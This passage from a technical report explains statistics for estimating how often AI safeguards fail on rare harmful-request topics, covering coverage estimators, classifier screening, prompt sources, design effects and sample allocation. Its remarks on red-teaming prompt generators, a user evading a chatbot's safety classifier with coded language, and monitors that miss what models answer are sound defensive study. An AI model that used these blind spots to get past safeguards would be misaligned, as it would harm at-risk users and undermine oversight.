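| 24 hours | about 5,100 | about 5,200 | 0.8 in a million |
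| 1 week | 5,392 | 5,408 | not given |

The 12-hour estimate was nearly a thousand paths above the final estimate, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths the fuzzer went on to find. Chao1 is a lower bound only on average, so an estimate from one sample can be too high. The fuzzer also violated the formulas' assumption that the chance of finding each path stays fixed, because it concentrates on inputs similar to those that have already revealed something new. Even so, in tests on six programs, Böhme found the estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer ran longer.

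The guarantee about crashes only partly carries over to safeguards. Böhme assumes that an input always behaves the same way, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and to two requests on the same topic. Even if every topic in a log has passed a test, the safeguard may still sometimes fail on some of them. The missing mass covers only failures on unseen topics.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the idea to machine-learning systems in use and extended it from situations with no examples to situations with too few. Blind-spot mass is the fraction of real use that falls in situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. If an evaluator considers a topic adequately covered only when the log has at least two requests about it, the blind-spot mass is the share of requests on topics seen once or not at all.

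By the same algebra as before, the Good-Turing method estimates the combined share of topics seen exactly once as about 2 × f₂ / n. In the invented log, this is 2 × 20 / 400, or 10%. Adding the 12% for unseen topics gives 22% for topics seen at most once. The shortcut of using the log's proportions directly gives unseen topics a share of zero and topics seen once a share of 48/400, for a total of 12%, little more than half the Good-Turing estimate.

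Pal and colleagues present the framework as a Good-Turing one but used the shortcut for their own results. With a minimum of five examples, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both movement data from wearable sensors and 275 hospital admissions. They take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general problem, but it may owe more to how finely they divided each dataset. In another set of sensor data, they raised the number of situations from 14 to 44 and then 78 by adding the wearer's orientation and the intensity of movement, and the blind-spot mass rose although the data were the same.

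### When the estimates fail

Both formulas depend heavily on the few dozen rarest topics in the log, so modest changes in how an evaluator collects or labels requests can overturn the result. The table shows the effects of some of these changes on the invented log.

| Version of the log | Requests | Topics seen once | Topics seen twice | Missing mass | Chao1 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 400 | 48 | 20 | 12% | 57.5 |
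| Eight requests on common topics wrongly labelled as eight new topics | 400 | 56 | 20 | 14% | 78.2 |
| Every user sends each request twice | 800 | 0 | 48 | 0% | 0 |
| Labels use only 12 broad categories, all common | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Every request counts as its own topic | 400 | 400 | 0 | 100% | no finite value |

Doubling the log by repeating every entry shows why dependent samples are a problem. The repeats reveal no new topics, but they leave no topic that appears only once, so the list appears complete. Real users create somewhat similar repeats when they rephrase a refused request, and a news story can send many people to one subject in the same week. Counting each user at most once per topic removes the repeats from rephrasing, and spreading the sample over several months helps with those from news stories.

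For a related reason, the formulas do not work on a benchmark. *SORRY-Bench* has exactly ten prompts in each category by design, so no category appears only once and the estimated missing mass is zero. That zero results from the decision to balance the categories, not from how many hazards the list covers.

A log also gives no sign of topics that nobody asks about. Böhme restricts all his claims to the inputs a fuzzer can generate, and compares the problem to a net that lets through any species smaller than its mesh. A log of harmful requests has a similar limit if a classifier selected the entries, because topics the classifier never recognises will be absent however long the log runs. Some people with dangerous aims may also avoid a chatbot that they expect to refuse or report them. And some hazards do not exist until models can help with them. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues mention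 the growing persuasiveness of language models, which led their team to consider how someone might use it to cause harm. Specialists and red teams have to supply these topics. The evaluator can test them as a separate stratum, but has no data for estimating their shares.

The last two rows of the table show that the number of missing topics has no meaning until the evaluator decides what counts as one topic. Any large list raises this problem. For example, *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a benchmark with a topic list generated by AI agents. The list has 7 broad areas, 51 categories and 265 subcategories, some of them overlapping, and any of these three numbers is a correct count of its topics.

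A workable rule is to put two requests under one topic if the same specialist could grade both answers and there is no reason to expect the safeguard to treat them differently. The evaluator should write the rule down before labelling the log, because someone who chooses the rule afterwards could get almost any estimate they wanted. A second person should check the label of every topic seen once, because eight mistakes among 400 requests raised the estimated minimum number of missing topics from 58 to 79. Giving the estimates at two levels of detail lets readers see how much the results depend on the rule.

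## Obtaining test prompts for rare topics

Once a topic is on the list, the evaluator can get prompts about it from logs of real conversations, from specialists or from a language model. Each source represents a different population of prompts, so a safeguard's failure rate on the same topic can depend on the source.

| Source | Population it represents | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Requests that one product's users sent in one period, minus the excluded ones | Omits users who opted out and requests that the search for the topic missed |
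| Specialists | Requests that a few knowledgeable people can imagine | Wording may be more explicit or better informed than a real user's |
| Language model | Text that the model tends to produce when asked for such requests | Repetitive, and easier or harder to refuse than real requests, depending on how the model was set up |

### Prompts from real use

Only logs show what people actually asked, and recent logs from the product being tested are best. Williams and colleagues predicted misbehaviour rates from recent ChatGPT conversations and were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. When they used WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, they were off by a factor of 2.44.

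Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation, it labelled about 5% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Those tests covered coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour, and often had obvious exam-like formats, so a plain harmful question might be harder to recognise as a test.

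However, the people an evaluator most wants to study may be missing from a log. The ChatGPT sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history. Someone with a dangerous aim seems more likely than most to opt out of data sharing or use Temporary Chats. The gap is bigger in public logs. The WildChat-4.8M release has had its toxic prompts removed, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a search for hazardous requests would mostly find those the filter missed.

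Logs also contain few requests about rare topics. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful request, one in two million would concern a topic that makes up 0.05% of harmful requests, like the obscure ones in the example programme. The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed would probably contain one such request or none.

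### Two-phase screening

A specialist can't read every request in a log large enough to contain a rare topic. Kalton and Anderson describe a two-phase design that reduces this work. Researchers first use a cheap, imperfect test to divide a large sample by how likely each person is to belong to the rare group. They then give an expensive, accurate test to the likely members and to few or none of the others. In a survey of neurological disorders in a rural US county, for example, a household questionnaire identified people for a neurologist to examine. For test prompts, a classifier screens the whole log and a specialist labels the requests it flags.

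Kalton and Anderson report two conditions, worked out by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, for the first phase to be worthwhile:

- The accurate test should cost at least six times as much as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times as much or more.
- Among the people the cheap test rejects, the proportion who belong to the rare group should be less than a quarter of the group's share of the whole population.

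False alarms matter less, because the second phase removes them.

Language models make the cost condition easy to meet. If a specialist's label costs $3 and a classifier's costs a tenth of a cent, the ratio is 3,000 to 1. The condition on misses is much harder. Suppose a log contains a million harmful requests, of which 500 concern one obscure topic:

| | Requests | On the topic | Share on the topic |
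|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Rejected by the classifier | 998,000 | 300 | 0.03% |

The classifier misses 60% of the prompts on the topic, although it looks excellent by two other measures. One in ten requests a specialist now reads is relevant, up from one in 2,000, and only three in 10,000 rejections are mistakes. Deming's limit for the rate of mistaken rejections would be 0.0125%, or about 125 missed prompts. A spot check would probably not reveal the problem, since a specialist who read 1,000 rejected requests would have a 74% chance of finding no relevant prompts.

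Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) carried out a much larger check in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*. They used a language model to label 124,757 discussions between software developers as toxic or not, then reviewed 1,874 doubtful cases by hand, which gave 946 toxic discussions. They also read 4,800 of the discussions that the model had called non-toxic and nobody had reviewed, and found that four (0.083%) were toxic. Across the roughly 122,000 discussions of that kind, this implies about 100 misses, or a tenth of all the toxic discussions. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval implies about 260, or more than a fifth.

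When a topic is rarer, even a careful check can be inconclusive. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. The screening model had flagged all six, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion it catches runs from 54% to 100%. Checking only the flagged conversations would not have shown how many cases the model missed. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), human reviewers judged 96.6% of one screening system's flags to be correct, but the researchers could not estimate how many cases it had missed because they had no representative sample.

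*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) used a language model to screen hospital notes and found 97% to 98% of those relevant to self-harm. The model flagged about 5% to 6.5% of all notes. Between 21% and 27% of the flagged notes were relevant, compared with between 1.1% and 1.7% of all notes. If only 0.05% of requests were on a topic, an equally accurate screen would raise so many false alarms that only about 1% of the flagged requests would be on that topic.

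### When the screen distorts the failure rate

Missing some prompts would do little harm if they resembled the ones the classifier found. But a classifier tends to find blunt requests, which a safeguard is also likely to stop. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four safety classifiers on harmful requests. Depending on the type of harm, they flagged requests that the model refused 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as requests it answered. If the ratio were 1.5 and the true failure rate on a topic were 20%, the rate among flagged prompts would be:

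0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 1.5) = 14%

A screen borrowed from another project can discard the very prompts that an evaluator of safeguards wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with Claude might weaken users' own judgement, began by using a small model to filter 1.5 million conversations. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations relevant to the study, but it was designed to discard those in which the user showed malicious intent.

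One remedy is to make the first phase more permissive. Kalton and Anderson cite a study of deafness in children that used a lower threshold for hearing loss in the home test than in the later laboratory test. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) took a similar approach with chat logs. It used one model to flag even doubtful matches, which produced 2,080 candidates, and a stronger model to cut these to 1,039.

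The other remedy is to label a random sample of the rejected requests as well. In the National Academies' *Improving Health Research on Small Populations* (2018), the statistician Marc Elliott describes a survey of Cambodian refugees in Long Beach, California. A local expert walked the area and judged from the outside which households were likely to be Cambodian. The researchers sampled every likely household and one in four of the others, so everyone had a chance of selection. Members of the target population lived in 58% of the likely households and 2% of the others.

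An evaluator who sampled one in 100 of the rejected requests in the invented log would label 9,980 requests and find about three of the 300 missing prompts. Three prompts are too few for a precise failure rate, but the evaluator would learn from them that the classifier had missed much of the topic. They might also show what kind of wording the classifier misses, which would help the evaluator write a better classifier.

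### Prompts from specialists

For many obscure topics, no available log contains enough requests, so someone has to write the test prompts. A specialist knows which questions would matter to a person planning harm and can exclude prompts that merely sound dangerous. The failure rate on these prompts shows how the safeguard handles requests as the specialist imagines them, which may differ from the requests real users would send.

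Real users can be much less direct. Stamatis and colleagues found that people often referred to self-harm obliquely. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours, and Ash's safety classifier did not react when the user later relied on the code alone. A researcher writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of such a code. A specialist may also write prompts with technical terms that a novice wouldn't know. These terms could bias the result in either direction, by making a request easier for the safeguard to recognise or by making it look like legitimate professional work.

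Several writers per topic are better than one. Each needs a description of the people they are imitating, including how much those people know and which language they use. If the evaluator has even a few real requests, the writers should see them before they start. The evaluator should also record who wrote each prompt, to check later whether one person's style produced most of the failures.

### Prompts from a language model

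Generated prompts cost almost nothing, which helps when a list has hundreds of topics, but they may be easier than human-written ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two human-written reading comprehension datasets. The new questions often met the original guidelines but were easier for models to answer. Generated safeguard prompts might similarly be easier to recognise as harmful, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

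Comparisons between models may hold despite such a bias. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between models' scores on generated questions and their scores on human-written ones. An evaluator might therefore trust generated prompts to rank models roughly, while doubting the failure rate measured for each.

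Some evidence on harmful text points the other way. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) took 200 harmful posts from 4chan and had models without safety training rewrite them. Tests on 184 pairs of originals and rewrites showed no significant difference. But each rewrite kept the meaning of a real post, so the comparison shows little about what a model would write from a topic name alone. The researchers also dropped the 16 rewrites that an automatic moderation tool no longer considered harmful, which may have included the subtlest ones.

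Generated prompts would also overstate the failure rate on ordinary requests if they were selected for making a model misbehave. Some red-teaming systems train a model to write prompts by rewarding it for each one that makes another model misbehave. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), this training greatly raises the success rate but makes the prompts very similar, while asking a model for prompts gives more variety and less success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) adds that when models learn repeatedly from narrowed outputs, they can lose the tails of the distribution, which are the part that matters for a test of rare requests.

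Evaluators can measure some of this loss. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) sorts generated content by type of harm and calculates the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the types are equally common. If a topic had four subtypes, an even split would give 2 bits, while 85% in one subtype and 5% in each of the others would give 0.85 bits. Prompts with high entropy can still be unrealistic, so a better check is to compare the model's failure rate on them with its failure rate on a small set of real or specialist-written prompts.

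### Prompt families and the design effect

Generated prompts often come in families, which are sets of paraphrases or copies of one template with the details changed. Human writers produce families too. A safeguard that blocks one prompt in a family will probably block the others, so 50 prompts from two templates provide much less information than 50 written separately.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a family. It is 0 if two members of a family are no more likely to have the same result than two unrelated prompts, and 1 if every member always has the same result. Let m be the number of prompts in each family and σ² the variance of a single result. The variance of the number of failures in a family is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

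mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent prompts it would be mσ². The design effect, the factor by which a sampling design multiplies the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size, is therefore:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give equally precise results. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. A test of 2,000 such prompts would be about as precise as one with 588 independent prompts.

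For a single topic with 50 prompts, the effective sample size can become tiny:

| How the 50 prompts are divided | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 separate prompts | 50 | 50 |
| 10 families of 5 | 36 | 17 |
| 2 families of 25 | 15 | 4 |

Adding more paraphrases to each family soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ, no matter how large the families are. For two families with a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 4. The evaluator should add new families instead.

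The same formula applies to prompts from one writer, requests from one user and several answers to one prompt. Kalton and Anderson point out that for a rare group spread evenly across clusters, m includes only the group's members in each cluster. A log with hundreds of messages per user is therefore no problem if each user sent only one or two about the topic.

### Privacy and safe handling

Using real requests raises privacy problems that are worse for rare topics. Williams and colleagues automatically removed account identifiers and identifying details, and published only aggregate results. But the subject of an unusual request may be enough to identify its sender, especially to other specialists in a small field.

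*Who's in Charge?* used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and has a language model summarise each group without quoting anyone at length. A specialist could use these summaries to write test prompts about things people really ask, though the summaries can't serve as prompts themselves. This approach protects users but loses their wording, which often determines whether a safeguard works.

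Outside evaluators usually cannot see private logs, and OpenAI acknowledges that this gives developers an advantage over auditors. As a compromise, the auditor could supply the topic list, the classifier and the grading instructions, and the developer could run them and return only the counts. The auditor would then have to trust the developer to run the test properly, or arrange for someone with access to check.

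Prompts on hazardous topics need protection even when no user's privacy is at stake. A specialist's prompt can contain dangerous details, and a collection of prompts that defeated a safeguard would reveal its weaknesses. Specialists can reduce the first risk by including only information that the person they are imitating would have. To reduce the second, the evaluator can restrict each specialist to their own topic and store the prompts and answers separately from the published results.

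Keeping the prompts secret also keeps them useful, because a developer that trained a model on them could improve its score without improving the safeguard. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* describes a similar arrangement for conversations linked to delusions, in which researchers published a small set of annotations and restricted access to the larger dataset. Safeguard evaluators could publish the number of prompts, families and writers for each topic, and let only approved reviewers inspect the prompts.

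## Dividing the test budget among topics and weighting the results

An evaluator must decide how many of the available prompts to use on each topic. Dividing them to estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible leaves few for obscure topics, and using enough to test every obscure topic properly makes that estimate less precise. Unless the prompts are divided in proportion to the topics' shares, the evaluator also has to weight the results before combining them.

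### Five allocation rules

An allocation rule sets the number of prompts for each stratum before the test begins. Let n be the total number of prompts, k the number in one stratum, and c the cost of one prompt there, including grading. As before, W is the stratum's share and p its failure rate. The standard deviation of a single result is σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the safeguard fails half the time. In the example programme, σ is about 0.07 for group A, 0.14 for group B and 0.40 for group C.

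| Rule | k is proportional to | A | B | C | Standard error of the overall rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | W | 1,800 | 180 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Equal, by topic | 1 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.26 |
| Neyman | W × σ | 1,585 | 315 | 100 | 0.18 |
| Cost-adjusted | W × σ / √c | 1,441 | 286 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Power, by topic, with q = 1/2 | W^q | 1,338 | 547 | 115 | 0.19 |

In the cost-adjusted row, the budget is $2,000, and a prompt costs $1 in groups A and B but $9 in group C, where a specialist has to grade the answer. The ninefold cost cuts the sampling rate to a third, so the obscure topics get one or two prompts each. In the other rows, every prompt costs the same.

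Proportional allocation matches the make-up of the target population. It is slightly more precise than a simple random sample because chance no longer affects how many prompts each group gets. But it gives each obscure topic only one prompt, and *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, from Statistics Canada, points out that calculating a standard error directly requires at least two. The paper suggests mixing proportional and equal allocation. In the example programme, an even mix would give each obscure topic ten or eleven prompts, and the overall rate would have a standard error of 0.19 points.

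Power allocation is another compromise. It gives each topic prompts in proportion to its size raised to a power q. Setting q to 1 makes the allocation proportional, setting it to 0 makes it equal, and values in between shift prompts from large topics to small ones. The original version, published by the statistician Michael Bankier in 1988, also multiplies by each topic's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a failure rate p this is √((1 − p)/p), so a topic with a 5% failure rate would get almost nine times as many prompts as an equally large topic with an 80% rate. This suits an evaluator who wants the same percentage error on every topic, since rare failures take more prompts to measure.

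### Why Neyman allocation is the most precise

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued for dividing a sample this way, although Tschuprow had published the same rule in 1923. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, the change dropped an earlier requirement that everyone have the same chance of selection.

When the evaluator samples each stratum separately, the variance of the overall rate is:

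Σ W²σ² / k

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive several allocation rules from the general problem of minimising Σ a/k when the prompt counts k must add up to n. At the minimum, an extra prompt must reduce the sum by the same amount in every stratum, since otherwise moving a prompt from one stratum to another would reduce it further. That amount is about a/k², so k is proportional to √a.

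Each topic contributes W²σ²/k to the variance of the overall rate, where W is the topic's weight, σ is the standard deviation of its test results, and k is its number of tests. For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when k is proportional to W × σ. If the cost per test, c, differs among topics, the last dollar spent on each topic has to reduce the variance by the same amount, which makes k proportional to W × σ / √c.

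Substituting the Neyman values of k into the variance gives (Σ Wσ)² / n. For the example programme, this is:

(0.0635 + 0.0126 + 0.0040)² / 2,000 = 0.0000032

Proportional allocation gives 0.0000039, so Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about 18%. The obscure topics get five prompts each instead of one.

σ is hard to know in advance because it depends on the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. Small errors in estimating it do little harm. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that precision changes little near the best mix of proportional and Neyman allocation. In the example programme, an even mix has a variance only 3% above the minimum.

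Large errors are more serious. If the evaluator believed that the safeguard failed on 0.05% of requests in group A when the true figure was 0.5%, the Neyman formula would move almost 500 prompts from A to the other groups, and the variance would be slightly higher than under proportional allocation. Choi and colleagues show that proportional allocation minimises a worst-case bound on the error that holds for any failure rates, so it is a sensible default when the evaluator knows little about those rates.

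### Guaranteeing a result for each obscure topic

Five prompts are too few to judge how well a safeguard handles a topic. If the safeguard fails on 5% of requests about the topic, five prompts will show no failures 77% of the time, and a single failure would make the observed failure rate 20%. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* describes the same tension in surveys that must estimate results for both small groups and the whole population. When the sampling frame identifies the small groups, the main question is how far to oversample them.

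Suppose the evaluator sends 59 prompts on each of the 20 obscure topics, 600 on group A and 220 on group B. (If all 59 prompts on a topic show no failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.)

| | Neyman allocation | 59 prompts per obscure topic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.18 points | 0.27 points |
| Standard error for an obscure topic with a 5% failure rate | 9.7 points | 2.8 points |
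| Standard error for a weak topic with an 80% failure rate | 18 points | 5.2 points |
| Chance that a topic with a 5% failure rate shows no failures | 77% | 5% |

The overall rate becomes less precise, but the evaluator can easily tell the four weak topics from the other sixteen. Adding about 1,030 prompts to group A would bring the overall standard error back to 0.18 points. These might be cheap, since the topics are familiar and prompts on them are plentiful. Grading the obscure topics is likely to cost more. At the prices in the cost-adjusted example, the whole design would cost $11,440.

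The design undertests the 50 topics in the middle group, B. They get only four or five prompts each, compared with 20 for each of the 30 topics in group A, so the test could easily miss a group B topic on which the safeguards are weak. Sending 59 prompts on each of the 100 topics would take 5,900 prompts. An evaluator who can't run that many should report results for group B as a whole and avoid claims about its individual topics.

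There are less drastic ways to balance the two aims. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* recommends minimising a weighted sum of the errors for the strata and the error for the whole population. In a simple version of this approach, the evaluator treats each topic as a stratum and adds v times the sum of the topics' variances to the variance of the overall rate. In the general problem above, a becomes σ²(W² + v), so:

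k is proportional to σ × √(W² + v)

Setting v to zero gives Neyman allocation again, and a large v makes the topics' shares almost irrelevant. With v = 0.0001 and σ = 0.40 for every obscure topic, groups A, B and C get about 613, 652 and 734 prompts. Each obscure topic gets about 37 prompts, and each topic in group B gets 13. The overall standard error is 0.26 points.

### Weighting the results

In the design with 59 prompts per obscure topic, the evaluator would expect 3 refusal failures in group A, 4.4 in group B and 236 in group C. Dividing the total by the 2,000 prompts gives a failure rate of about 12%, almost 15 times the true rate. The unweighted rate is so high because 59% of the prompts concern topics that make up 1% of requests.

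The stratified estimator corrects this by calculating a failure rate for each stratum and multiplying it by the stratum's share:

0.90 × 3/600 + 0.09 × 4.4/220 + 0.01 × 236/1,180 = 0.83%

Random sampling within a stratum gives an unbiased estimate of that stratum's failure rate. The weighted sum of these estimates is therefore an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, provided the shares are correct and every stratum has at least one prompt. How the budget is divided affects only the precision.

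The Horvitz-Thompson estimator extends the same idea to any design with known inclusion probabilities. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952. Let N be the number of requests in the target population, y equal 1 for a request that produces a refusal failure and 0 otherwise, and π be the request's inclusion probability. The estimate is:

(1/N) × Σ y/π, summed over the sampled requests

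A request enters this sum with probability π and contributes y/π when it does, so on average it contributes π × y/π = y. Adding these averages over all N requests and dividing by N gives the true failure rate. In a stratified sample, π is k/(N × W) for every request in a given stratum, and the formula reduces to the stratified estimator. The general form is useful when inclusion probabilities vary within a stratum, for example because some topics appear on two of the evaluator's source lists.

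*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes a weakness of this method: small inclusion probabilities can give the estimate a large variance, because a few observations carry very large weights. In the design above, one failure in group A adds 0.15 percentage points to the estimated overall rate, as much as 177 failures in group C. Group A therefore contributes nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate, even though the safeguard works best there. In about 5% of tests, its 600 prompts would produce no failures, and the estimate would be only about 0.4%.

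Weighting items individually makes this problem worse if the selection probabilities come from a poor prediction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two such methods, which used a cheaper model's uncertainty to choose which questions to grade. Neither did better than uniform sampling. When the cheaper model was confident about a question that the tested model found hard, that question had a low chance of selection and a huge weight if selected. The researchers switched to strata, which are groups of questions that share one weight.

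### How much precision the weights cost

A common summary of the loss from unequal weights is the effective sample size proposed by the statistician Leslie Kish. If w is the weight of a prompt and the sums cover all prompts, it is:

(Σw)² / Σw²

A prompt's weight is W/k, which is 0.0015 in group A, 0.00041 in group B and 0.0000085 in group C. The weights add up to 1, so the effective sample size is:

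1 / (600 × 0.0015² + 220 × 0.00041² + 1,180 × 0.0000085²) ≈ 721

By this measure, 2,000 prompts give about as much precision as 721 equally weighted ones, a design effect of 2.8. The same formula explains the design effect of 1.26 that Elliott reports in *Probability Sampling Methods for Small Populations* for the survey of Cambodian refugees in Long Beach. People in the households judged likely to qualify had a weight of 1, and people in the less heavily sampled households had a weight of 4. The design cut screening costs by 57%, or by 46% after allowing for the lost precision.

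Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally in every stratum, which can be far from true for safeguards. Results in group A vary little, so giving its prompts large weights reduces precision less than the formula implies. This design estimates the overall rate as precisely as a simple random sample of about 1,105 prompts, not the 721 given by the formula. The formula also underestimates the effective size of the Neyman design, giving about 1,860 instead of 2,570.

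The figure of 721 is therefore a useful warning about the weights, but the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the strata. Neither figure applies to the obscure topics, because all 59 prompts on each of those topics have the same weight and count in full.

### When oversampling pays

Oversampling always yields more prompts from the chosen stratum, but it may do little for the overall rate. Kalton and Anderson calculated how much Neyman allocation improves an estimate of how common a rare trait is, compared with proportional allocation. They divided a population into two strata, one of them richer in cases. For a trait that 5% of the population has, the results include:

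| Prevalence in the richer stratum | Fraction of all cases in that stratum | Variance relative to proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, twice the average | 20% | 0.98 |
| 20%, four times the average | 80% | 0.68 |
| 50%, ten times the average | 50% | 0.85 |
| 50%, ten times the average | 100% | 0.10 |

They conclude that oversampling a stratum brings a sizeable gain only when cases are highly concentrated in it and it contains a substantial proportion of all cases. Even at ten times the average prevalence, oversampling a stratum with half the cases reduces the variance by only 15%, because the other half are scattered through a much larger group.

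Group C meets only one of these conditions. Its failure rate is 24 times the average, but it contains only 24% of the failures. Merging groups A and B and applying Neyman allocation to the resulting two strata would reduce the variance by 13%. Using 59 prompts per obscure topic is therefore worthwhile only if it is valuable to know each topic's own failure rate.

The same two conditions matter when the evaluator has to search a log for prompts on a topic. Kalton and Anderson found that, for estimating an average within the rare group when all costs are equal, the best ratio of sampling rates between two strata is the square root of the ratio of the group's prevalence in each. In the log of a million harmful requests from the discussion of screening, 10% of the requests flagged by the classifier were on the topic, compared with 0.03% of the rejected ones, so the best ratio is about 18 to 1.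 A specialist who read all 2,000 flagged requests should therefore read about 55,000 rejected ones.

That search would find about 216 prompts on the topic, but the 16 from the rejected pile would each carry a weight of 18, so the effective sample size would be only about 44. The specialist would read about 1,290 requests for each effective prompt, compared with 2,000 under random reading. Although the classifier made relevant requests 200 times as concentrated, it would reduce the reading per effective prompt by only 36% because it missed 60% of the relevant requests.

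The gain shrinks further when following up a case costs more. In one of Kalton and Anderson's examples, the variance ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.76 when studying a member of the rare group costs ten times as much as rejecting a non-member. Evaluators may face a similar difference, since checking a prompt's topic takes less work than grading an answer.

Surveys often skip the poorer stratum when it contains very few cases. Kalton and Anderson accept this if the people left out are not too different from the rest, but warn that the data used to justify the exclusion are often out of date. When testing safeguards, this similarity is doubtful because the requests a classifier misses may also be the ones that get past the safeguard.

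### When the shares are uncertain

The weights are correct only if the shares are, and an evaluator seldom knows an obscure topic's share to within a factor of two. The following table varies group C's share while keeping group A ten times as large as group B and all three failure rates unchanged.

| Group C's share of harmful requests | Overall failure rate | Fraction of failures in group C |
|---|---|---|
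| 0.1% | 0.66% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.83% | 24% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 62% |

The highest overall rate is about one percentage point above the lowest. This gap is more than three times the standard error in the design with 59 prompts per obscure topic, and sending more prompts would not narrow it. Each extra percentage point in group C's share raises the overall rate by about 0.19 percentage points.

If the evaluator estimates the shares from a random log of harmful requests, the extra variance is easy to calculate. It is approximately:

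Σ W × (p − P)² / L

Here P is the overall failure rate and L is the number of requests in the log. For a log of 400 requests, this would raise the standard error from 0.27 to about 0.29 points. Even a modest log is therefore good enough if it is a random sample of the target population.

The greater danger is that it isn't, or that the mix of requests changes after the evaluator collects it. Kalton and Anderson describe a similar problem with surveys that rely on the latest census. By the time of the survey, the rare group has often spread out, so the oversampled areas contain fewer of its members than expected and precision improves less.

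Errors in the topic shares do not affect the failure rates for individual topics. If evaluators publish those rates, readers can apply their own shares. For example, a developer may have better usage data, or a regulator may be worried about a sudden rise in interest in one topic. The overall rate should come with a range based on plausible shares, separate from the confidence interval for sampling error.

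### Tests on language models in 2026

Researchers have recently tried Neyman-style allocation on language models, using a cheap model or automatic judge to estimate σ, the standard deviation within each group. Most of these studies concern accuracy or answer quality, where human labeling is the expensive step.

Liu, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer each benchmark question ten times. They sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed, and used the smaller model's consistency to estimate σ. They compared the mean squared error of several rules with that of uniform sampling on MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions. The figures below are averages over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

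| Rule | Error relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Power, with q = 1/2 | 86.3% |
| Neyman with estimated σ | 83.7% |
| Neyman with true σ | 82.8% |

Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling (22.9% on average) to reach the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, it needed 22 labels where uniform sampling needed 30. About half the improvement came from dividing the questions into strata, and the rest came from allocating labels unequally.

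To limit the effect of errors in the estimates, the method added 0.75 to each estimated σ. Because σ can't exceed 0.5, no stratum was sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. Differences of a few points in the table may also be noise, since the estimated values of σ appeared to work better than the true ones at a budget of 100 labels.

Equal allocation did about as well as proportional allocation in that test, but much worse in one by Choi and colleagues. They divided GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions into strata by the model's stated confidence. Most answers fell into a few strata, so equal allocation gave the tiny strata as many labels as the large ones. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with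 the true σ. Knowing σ exactly therefore barely improved on proportional allocation.

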